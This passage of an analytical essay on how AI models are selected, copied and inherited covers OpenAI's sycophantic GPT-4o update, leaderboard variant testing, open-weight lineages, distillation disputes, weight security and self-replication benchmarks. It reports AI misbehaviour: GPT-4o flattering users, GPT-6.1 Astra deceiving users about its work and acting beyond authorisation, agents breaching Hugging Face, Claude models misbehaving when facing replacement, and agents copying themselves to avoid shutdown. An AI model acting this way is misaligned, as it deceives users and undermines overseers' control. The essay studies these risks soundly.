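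It is also unclear how long such repairs last. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, a common part of building a new model from an old one's weights.

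## Records of which models developers release and withdraw

In the experiments on inherited traits, researchers chose which model would teach the next one, so only developers' own decisions can show whether a trait affects a model's chances of being released, kept in service or built on. Companies publish little about the candidates they reject, and the public evidence comes mostly from a few episodes in which something went wrong or customers complained.

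### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In early 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI had made five major updates to it since its launch in May 2024 without changing its name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff often test many small changes to the training separately, combine them into one model, and decide whether to launch it. Each update was therefore a generation of checkpoints, which a count of numbered releases would miss.

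The April 2025 update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, to the several already used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

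Changing the weight of a signal can reverse the direction of training. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 points lower than a plain one on the main signal and 3 points higher on user feedback. If the main signal counts for 80 percent of the total and user feedback for 20 percent, the flattering answer scores 1 point lower overall (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3), and training discourages flattery. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores half a point higher, and training encourages flattery. Several changes to the weights can together reverse the direction, even though each may look harmless when staff test it alone.

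The finished candidate did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests focused on harm by malicious users, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who talk to each new model at length said the candidate's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good results from tests and users, and launched the update.

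The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It was flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Staff changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, and this took about 24 hours. The flattering version had been in general use for less than a week.

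Users tended to reward agreeable answers, so flattery was part of what the new signal measured, not a hitchhiking trait. The trial with users relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training and selection pushed in the same direction, as in the earlier illustration with five candidates.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. Flattery may please someone on the first day and become tiresome or harmful after a month, but a short trial records only the first reaction. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

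The reversal was quick partly because the fault was easy to see. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and many of them could recognise flattery in an ordinary conversation. The lethal gene in Holstein cattle, by contrast, went unnoticed for almost fifty years because each lost pregnancy looked like any other. OpenAI also controlled the servers and still had the previous version, so it could replace the update for everyone within a day. The episode is good evidence that a developer can undo a bad choice when the trait is obvious, but little evidence about faults that are rare or that only experts would notice.

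OpenAI also changed how it chooses models. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking launches over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when user trials look good. The earlier calculation with the breeder's equation assumed ten rounds of selection for the same trait. If somebody notices a failure and the developer revises its criteria, the unwanted trait will move less far than that calculation implies.

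### Twenty-seven candidates before Llama 4

OpenAI rarely says how many candidates it compares. We have a better count for Meta because it tested many candidates on Chatbot Arena, a public website run by LMArena. Anyone can type a question there, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score on a leaderboard that AI companies cite in their advertising.

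Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They also identified 10 from Google. A company could test variants privately and publish only the best one's score. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

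The gain from picking the best variant depends on how much the variants differ. Singh and colleagues estimate the best one's lead over the average as

lead ≈ √(σ²ₜ + σ²ₙ) × √(2 ln *N*)

where *N* is the number of variants, σₜ is the standard deviation of their true scores, and σₙ is the standard deviation caused by luck in the voting. After 3,000 votes, σₙ is about 6.3 points. The formula gives somewhat high results for small numbers of variants. The exact selection intensity for the best of 27 is 2.0 standard deviations, while √(2 ln 27) is about 2.6.

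If the true spread were 20 points, as in the paper's example, the best of 27 variants would lead the average by about 42 points and win about 56 percent of comparisons with an average variant. Roughly 38 of the 42 points would reflect a real difference, and the rest would be luck. In the paper's own simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for only ten variants, which conflicts with the main text.

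The organisers rejected much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread in the simulation arbitrarily, and that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would raise a score by only about 11 points, a gain that would fade as new users voted. They also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for and that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, they planned to mark the model's score as provisional until it received 2,000 new votes.

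The two sides seem to be estimating different things. If 50 variants were identical, the best would still score about 14 points above the average by luck, which is close to LMArena's figure. Singh and colleagues' larger figures include real differences between variants. Luck is the main problem for anyone who wants to know whether the leaderboard exaggerates a model's quality, and collecting new votes solves it. The real differences matter more for selection, because they could pass to a successor. LMArena counts finding a developer's best model as a benefit of the site, which is how selection by voters would work.

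Singh and colleagues also tried the practice with Cohere's models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena objected that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, and so do those for the different versions, though only slightly. The trial shows ranks are unstable, but it is too small to measure how much Cohere's variants really differed.

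### The style of the winning variant

Meta's launch announcement reported an LMArena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. LMArena later published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model to appeal to human voters (Willison, 2025; Willison).

The variant's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The standard Maverick model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, thirty places below the variant. Many scores on the leaderboard were close together, so the gap in rank exaggerates the difference in quality, but voters clearly preferred the variant.

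The style could be a hitchhiking trait, or it could have won votes itself. LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the arena at the time, had estimated how much length and formatting affect votes and adjusted the scores accordingly. The rankings changed noticeably, with some small models falling and several larger ones rising. The Decoder reported that Meta's variant fell from second place to fifth with LMArena's version of this adjustment switched on.

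Length and formatting therefore seem to have won the variant some votes, but they explain only a small part of its advantage over the standard model. The adjustment did not include emojis or cheerfulness, which LMArena added later. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) describes that later work as observational, because models that write more cheerfully may also give better answers. A controlled test would show voters the same answers with and without emojis. If the votes did not change, the emojis would be a hitchhiking trait.

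But this style probably did not reproduce at all, because Meta used one variant to win votes and published the weights of another. Users noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

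The arena could also influence models through its users' questions, which developers receive when they offer models through their own servers. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of data, with different shares of arena data. The win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5 percent with no arena data to 49.9 percent when 70 percent of the data came from the arena. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. LMArena pointed out that the comparison used 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge, so it cannot show how real voters would have responded. Even so, the experiment suggests that training on a crowd's questions can adapt a model to that crowd much more than picking the best of 27 variants does.

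A shared leaderboard also weakens Boudry's argument that a variety of breeders will pull AI systems in different directions. By LMArena's own count, developers have run more than 300 tests of unreleased models on the site. If five companies choose their releases by the same crowd's votes, they will all favour whatever that crowd likes, even without agreeing on a goal.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

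OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many paying customers objected, and the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, as Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports. Some users had become attached to the model's people-pleasing manner, which suggests that the April rollback removed an extreme version of the trait but left a milder one. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred how GPT-4o talked.

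OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, six months after restoring it and about two weeks after announcing the date. By then only 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates how attached its fans were, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, and most ChatGPT users don't pay. Even 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people, but this time their objections did not stop the withdrawal.

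The episode resembles the earlier example of a model that users protect from withdrawal, except that the protection came from users' attachment, which does not require the model to plead. GPT-4o's time in ChatGPT grew by 40 percent, from about 15 months to about 21. This longer survival would count as selection for being hard to withdraw only if it also affected which traits later models have.

To demonstrate selection here, a researcher would need to show that OpenAI built a later model from GPT-4o's weights, or trained one on its answers, and did so at least partly because users had kept GPT-4o in service. The researcher would also need a comparison model trained the same way but without the GPT-4o material. If users became equally attached to both models, the later model's appeal would not be inherited from GPT-4o. Only OpenAI could run this comparison, using its own records.

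OpenAI says that what it learned from GPT-4o influenced GPT-5 and later models, particularly their tone and conversational style, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*. This could happen without the later models inheriting GPT-4o's weights or training on its outputs, because designers can imitate a popular style by rewriting instructions or changing the reward signals. The trait would then spread without the old model gaining any descendants.

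The imitation also made GPT-4o easier to withdraw. Techzine reports that OpenAI considered the withdrawal workable because of improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A model is hard to withdraw only while users can't get what they like about it elsewhere. Once its successors share its manner, they compete with it for the same users, so a trait can become more common while the model that made it popular becomes easier to withdraw. Users might still object strongly if OpenAI tried to remove that manner from every model at once.

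### Rejecting a more capable model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing demanding tasks without help, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays a report in the Wall Street Journal. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two safety evaluations.

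One problem was that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes deceived users about what it had and had not done. The other was that it went beyond what users had authorised, carrying on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools when doing so might have been unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

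Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy when it meets obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. This fits Müller and colleagues' claim that usefulness and controllability conflict, and selecting for persistence may also favor overstepping. A model that learns to keep going when a password is missing may also learn to find another way in. OpenAI would need to compare many candidate models to know how closely the two traits are linked, because a single model can have both by chance.

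The decision is evidence against the strongest version of Hendrycks's argument from competition. OpenAI gave up a more capable product during close rivalry, a day before its annual developer conference. It rejected a candidate that showed deceit, as Boudry and Friederich expect breeders to do.

But this is one decision made under unusual pressure. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case and notes that OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face and gained access to an Australian health database in the preceding months. OpenAI also gave up little by withholding the model, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company that faced a year's delay, or that had no recent public scandal, might choose differently. And the tests could count against GPT-6.1 Astra only because they detected its deception,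 so a model that deceived people in ways the tests missed would have had a better chance of being released.

Shelving a release also does not end a lineage. OpenAI still has the model's weights and can train the same base model further to correct its faults. If GPT-6.2 Astra was made this way, the rejected model is its ancestor or close relative, and traits that the correction did not change could have survived. If OpenAI instead started again from GPT-6 Astra's weights, the rejection removed everything new in GPT-6.1 Astra, good and bad. A company's choice of which checkpoint to build on affects what later models inherit more than its choice of which to sell, but companies announce the first choice much less often.

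### Withdrawal without deletion

A developer can withdraw a model from one product and keep it available in another. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but said that the model would stay in the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their software. It treated GPT-5.1 the same way in March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, including those it has withdrawn, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement by a newer version. A model that has learned to avoid deletion has less to gain by resisting withdrawal if its weights will be kept, but this helps only if the model's behaviour responds to the difference between withdrawal and deletion.

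Bad behaviour in tests contributed to this policy of keeping models from being erased, but the policy does not select for resistance among released models. Selection requires some variants to do better than others because of the trait, and Anthropic's commitment covers compliant and resistant models equally. The effect would be different if a company preserved only models that objected or whose users objected.

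Preserving old models makes their evolution harder to control. In Lo and Zhao's model, control has a lasting effect only if it eliminates a type completely, but developers can always bring back a stored AI system. Like seeds in a seed bank, stored weights leave no descendants until somebody uses them. A developer might reload an old system to recover a skill that its successors have lost, and bring back a forgotten fault with it. But preserved weights also let researchers test old systems for faults that nobody knew about at the time, much as geneticists traced the Holstein mutation to a bull born in 1962.

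### Whether releases have favoured resistance to deletion

None of these records shows that developers' choices have favoured models that resist deletion. Users' ratings favoured flattery in April 2025, and OpenAI rolled back the resulting update. Arena voters favoured a style that the publicly released model lacked. Users' attachment kept GPT-4o in service longer, but there is no evidence that this gave it more descendants. In the clearest case of a developer rejecting a model for its behaviour, OpenAI cited deception and exceeding authorisation, not resistance to shutdown.

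The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a moderate effect would be hard to detect in so few releases. Suppose one candidate in five resists deletion, and selection for this trait doubles the chance that a released model has it, from 20 to 40 percent. Of ten models released, four would then be resistant on average, compared with two if the trait made no difference. But four or more would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time, so even a full record of one company's ten releases could not establish whether the trait affects release.

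Fifty releases from five companies would be much more informative. The expected numbers would be 20 and 10, and chance alone would very rarely produce 20. The companies would have to run the same test for resistance on every serious candidate, including those they rejected, and publish the results. They would also have to report which checkpoint each new model came from.

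## Models copied by many parties: open weights and distillation

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can alter a copy and offer the result to others. Many people do this through Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. Each model there has a public page, so researchers can trace who built on which models, which they can't do for OpenAI's or Anthropic's internal checkpoints.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

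Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, rebuilt family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They relied on tags that people can add when they upload an altered model to name its parent. The tags cover fine-tuning (further training), quantization (storing the weights less precisely to save memory), adapters (small sets of extra weights) and merges (combining the weights of several models). IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Only two of its eighteen direct children had children of their own. The deepest trees on the site had nearly 40 generations.

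To measure how alike two relatives were, Laufer and colleagues treated each model's record as its DNA. The record lists things like the licence, the languages and the task the model is meant for. They counted the terms in each record, gave rare terms more weight, and so turned every record into a list of numbers. The similarity of two lists, *u* and *v*, is

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

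The similarity score is 1 if two records contain the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share no terms. The comparison used only fine-tuned models with a single parent.

Relatives were more alike than random pairs, but siblings were more like each other than like their parent. Random copying errors would make siblings less alike than parent and child. If each child independently changed 20 percent of its parent's terms, it would keep 80 percent, while two siblings would both keep only about 64 percent (0.8 × 0.8). Siblings end up closer to each other only if they tend to change in the same way, which is why Laufer and colleagues call the changes directed. For example, two people might each take a model listed as working in ten languages and list their own version as English-only.

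| Trait | Usual change from parent to child | How strong the pattern was |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | From restrictive or commercial terms to freer ones | 15% of children had a different licence, and 84% of the changes fitted one ordering |
| Languages | From many to a few, usually including English | The number of languages fell steeply |
| Documentation | Shorter and more standardised | The child's description was about half as long, and about 30% of derivatives had automatically generated text |
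| Task | From basic processing of text or speech to generation and then classification | 23% of children had a different task, and 95% of the changes fitted one ordering |

(The researchers call these trends "drifts", but they are not drift in the biological sense.)

Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on an altered model to include the licence terms. When the licence changed between a Gemma model and its child, though, the new licence was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement. Relabelling a model does not cancel the original terms, but it means the developer can't rely on them reaching people who download a grandchild.

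All of this evidence comes from models' labels rather than their behaviour. A model labelled as English-only may still answer in Chinese, because its parent learned both languages. Fine-tuning software also fills in parts of the record automatically, so two siblings' labels may match only because their makers used the same software. The averages for siblings mostly reflect very large families, since a model with 500 children has 124,750 pairs of siblings and a model with two children has one.

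Directed change can also occur without selection. In the Price equation, these trends belong to the term for change between parent and offspring. Descriptions probably get shorter because long ones are tedious to write, which could happen even if nobody preferred models with short descriptions.

### What publishing the weights loosens

Open weights allow far more variants than a company tests before a release, but selection among them is much weaker than their number would allow, because nobody tests them all. The best of 10,000 candidates lies about 3.9 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.2 for the best of five. But someone who needs a model for summarising contracts tries two or three popular ones and takes whichever works.

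Generations can also be much shorter, because fine-tuning a small model may take an afternoon. Even so, a trait with a 5 percent copying advantage would grow from 1 percent of a population to only about 6.6 percent in 40 generations. The models at the ends of the long branches also have few users. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 analysis of Hugging Face downloads, found that 7 percent went to models that had gone through two or more series of derivations.

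The larger changes are that the original developer no longer makes all the choices and that no one can undo a choice for everyone. If one person trains a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests, the developer can't veto the change. It also can't reverse the change for all users, the way OpenAI reversed its flattering update to GPT-4o, because anyone who still has a copy can upload it again.

### A few base models with many descendants

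Although anyone can alter an open model, most people start from the same few families. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models from 24 organisations. Downloads of these models reached 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 69 percent of the new derivatives in February 2026, up from 1 percent in January 2024. Meta's Llama family peaked at 44 percent in August 2024, then fell to 11 percent.

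The effective number of families, a standard measure of such concentration, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For February 2026 it is about 2, no matter how the remaining 20 percent was divided. This somewhat overstates the concentration because Qwen includes dozens of models, and Laufer and colleagues count different sizes of Qwen model as separate families because each is published as its own base. Lambert and Brand also counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and a parent on their list. Still, a hidden fault in a checkpoint that Alibaba chooses could reach a large share of the models that other people make.

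Qwen's rise was fast compared with the earlier calculations. The odds that a new derivative had a Qwen model as its parent grew about 220-fold in 25 months, or 24 percent a month. Unlike the slow spread of a small blind advantage, this growth came from people switching to models they found better or more convenient while Alibaba kept releasing new ones.

Such switching also limits how much change can build up in the branches. When users move from Llama to Qwen, forty generations of alterations to a Llama model don't carry over unless somebody trains a Qwen model on that model's outputs or copies the method. Old families can still persist for a long time. Llama kept its share of about a tenth despite few new releases.

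Training a model that others want to build on is still rare. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, a 2025 survey of new models, found that nearly half came from organisations that were small or had released only one model, but that a few large laboratories produced much of the most prominent work.

Copying a model file is nearly free, but somebody has to pay for the hardware to run each instance. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At half a byte per weight, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about 44 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Demand was so high that Moonshot ran out of computing power and stopped accepting new users within days, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. The cost of hardware may be why about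 three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights, which can run on one good card.

### How far open models lag

The most capable open models are close behind the closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability. The gap in scores is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

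The lag is longer on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity in October 2026, and about 7 months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that were also true of Epoch's general index, the four-month lag there would be closer to eight. The post adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may serve a degraded version.

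A closed developer that keeps control of its weights has a short period, about four months, in which nobody else can alter a model of similar ability. At its recent pace, OpenAI releases about two leading models in that time. The developer can use the period to find and fix faults, but this helps with open models only if their developers also learn what it found.

### Copying a model through its answers

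Keeping a model's weights private does not prevent distillation, because anyone who can buy the model's answers can train another model on them. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this, according to Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models, as Lawfare reported. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries.

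Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detail. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. Anthropic said it recognised the campaigns by their repetitive prompts, which concentrated on a few skills. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

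More accusations followed:

- In April the White House accused mainly China-based groups of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).
- In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.
- In July the White House said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3.
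- In September three US agencies named six Chinese companies and said they had collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

The companies have said little. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's allegations when *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported on the February disclosures. Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims groundless and distillation a neutral, common practice, and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, the same newspaper reported (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).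 Some independent researchers also objected that the claim about Kimi K3 lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

Outsiders can't check most of these numbers. Anthropic can see the questions that reach its servers, but it has only indirect evidence of what users did with the answers. The general practice is better documented. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records and found that distillation of American models had spread from research into industry, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in The Straits Times. In one project, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model.

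Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the short lag of Chinese models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

### What a distilled model inherits

A distilled model learns mainly what its makers ask the teacher about. A campaign focused on programming transfers programming skill but may include hardly any examples of the teacher refusing a dangerous request. Anthropic argues that models made this way are ["unlikely to retain those safeguards"](). The claim supports Anthropic's case for tighter rules, but it is also technically plausible. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen conversations on the developer's servers, and a student can't learn those by imitating answers. The student also doesn't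 get the teacher's full range of abilities, and it still needs a capable base model and a lot of computing power.

Distillation can copy habits that the student's developer didn't choose, if they appear in the teacher's answers. Soon after Kimi K3's launch, a screenshot circulated in which it called itself Claude. The Insider reported that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, then found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. Moonshot probably didn't want its model to identify itself as a competitor's, so this looks like a hitchhiking trait, though the model could also have picked it up from conversations with Claude that people had posted online. Traits that don't appear in the text are less likely to pass between rivals' models, because subliminal learning works best when teacher and student share a base model.

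Distillation also gives closed models descendants their developers did not plan. In February 2026, the month OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time, researchers in China published a paper on training a smaller model with plans written by GPT-4o. They presumably chose it for its skill, not because users were attached to it. If MiniMax did switch its traffic to the newest Claude within a day, it also chose a parent model for its ability. Models that are good at profitable tasks therefore tend to leave more descendants of this kind and to pass on whatever habits are visible in their answers.

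Distillation allows a model to inherit traits from more than one developer. The Qwen model trained on o1's answers got its weights from Alibaba and part of its behaviour from OpenAI. If Alibaba trained later Qwen models on the Claude responses it allegedly collected, a habit of Claude's could spread to many of the derivatives that hobbyists and small companies make. The Hugging Face trees would not show this unless somebody declared it, because the tags that Laufer and colleagues used record changes to weights, not training on another model's outputs. Several lineages that look separate could then share a blind spot, as the Holstein herds shared Chief's mutation.

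### Many breeders with similar tastes

Boudry calls this kind of copying breeding by many breeders, while Müller and colleagues think it looks more like ecology. So far the records fit Boudry's description better, because people decide which base model to alter, what to train it on, whether to publish the result and whether to pay for running it. Lambert and Brand warn that automated programs inflate download counts, but downloading the same file repeatedly creates no new variants.

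The records give much less support to his argument that a variety of breeders will pull AI systems in different directions. If they did, about as many models would move from licence A to licence B as from B to A. Instead, 94 percent of the trends between pairs of common licences fit a single ordering, although no central authority set it. Thousands of uploaders made similar changes because they had similar tools and reasons.

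Selection among openly released models is closer to Darwin's unconscious selection than to a breeding programme. Because most users build on a few base models, developers can partly make up for the lack of culling by releasing better ones. Alibaba, for example, can't recall a faulty Qwen model, but it can release a replacement. The speed at which people abandoned Llama suggests that many would switch within a year or two, though those who wanted the fault would keep the old model.

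An ecology in the stricter sense would require traits that increase copying whether or not people want them. Researchers could look for such traits using public records of which models were derived from which. They could take several hundred models fine-tuned from the same base, test each for flattery or refusal to follow instructions, and count how many models had been derived from each a year later. They would need to compare models with similar skill and publicity, since popular uploaders attract more copying whatever their models are like. If the flattering models had more derivatives, researchers could interview the people who made those derivatives to find out whether they had wanted flattery or had not noticed it.

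## Theft, self-copying and AI-led development

A developer that publishes its model weights deliberately gives up control over copying. A developer that keeps them private can still lose control if somebody steals the weights, if a model copies its own weights, or if staff let models take over decisions about what to copy.

### Security levels for weights

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote a report for RAND, an American research organisation, on how developers can protect their weights from theft. They identified 38 kinds of attack and estimated which attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They also defined five security levels. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs. According to the talk *Security*, level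 3 concerns more advanced criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 a state that has made the developer a priority target.

In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or slightly below. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), at that level they could withstand conventional attacks but would remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify the report. But neither company disputed the rating in the replies that ProtoThema relays. Anthropic said countering state-backed attackers would take more investment, and OpenAI said it used several layers of protection.

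In September, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). Reaching code is different from reaching model weights, and a low rating is not evidence that anyone has taken a model. But a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice, and the lack of a public report of theft is only weak evidence that none has happened.

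Several proposals aim at level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to specify what an AI data centre would need for a plausible chance of stopping the world's most capable attackers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a US national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. A shared programme makes sense because tighter security can slow research, so a company that adopts it alone may fall behind. Hendrycks describes this kind of competitive pressure, which here works against custody.

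Valuable knowledge can also leak when the weights are safe. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to obtain a developer's methods and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of those methods. A rival that learns a training method this way has inherited something only if reused designs count as heredity, as Hendrycks holds they do.

### What a theft would change

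A single successful theft is enough to weaken developers' control over copying. If each of five frontier developers has a 5 percent chance of having its weights stolen in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft is about 23 percent in one year and 72 percent over five years. A careful developer can protect only its own lineage of models.

A stolen model would probably spread less than an open one. A spy agency has good reasons to keep stolen weights secret, because publishing them would give them to its rivals and reveal the theft. Two organisations would then control the model instead of one. The agency is also a breeder, but it may want something quite different from what the developer wants. It can run the model without the developer's safeguards, train it further for its own purposes, and start a branch that the developer can't inspect or delete.

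A theft could also undo earlier selection, because a thief might take a model the developer rejected. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it deceived users, but somebody who wanted a persistent hacking agent might prefer it to the model OpenAI released. Developers who keep old and rejected weights for research give thieves more to choose from. The simplest protection is to keep fewer copies in fewer places.

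Stealing a model may give the thief only a brief advantage in general abilities. The best open models are only a few months behind the closed ones, so the thief could wait and download something comparable, though the wait would be longer for cybersecurity skills. Level 5 security would be much more valuable if open models did not soon gain the most dangerous abilities too.

### Tests of self-copying

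The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether models could copy themselves without human help. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations in four groups:

- obtaining the model's weights;
- obtaining computing power;
- getting a copy to run on the new machines;
- keeping access to those machines.

The tasks include buying time from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 percent by summer 2025.

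The average does not show that the five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to get copies running and to keep their access. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where a model would have to complete all the steps in order without anyone noticing. It had also seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously. AISI added that even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in practice, or that it would try.

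These results are more than a year old, and agents have become much better at long tasks since then. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests and took credentials and some private data, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions no copied weights. An agent that can do this has some of the skills needed to steal its own weights, so developers shouldn't assume that agents still have the weaknesses they had in 2025.

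### The claim that models have crossed a red line

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that agents they built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, had copied themselves. Some agents used copying to avoid shutdown or to create a chain of copies. Pan and colleagues warned that this could lead to an uncontrolled population of AI systems that take over more computers and cooperate against people.

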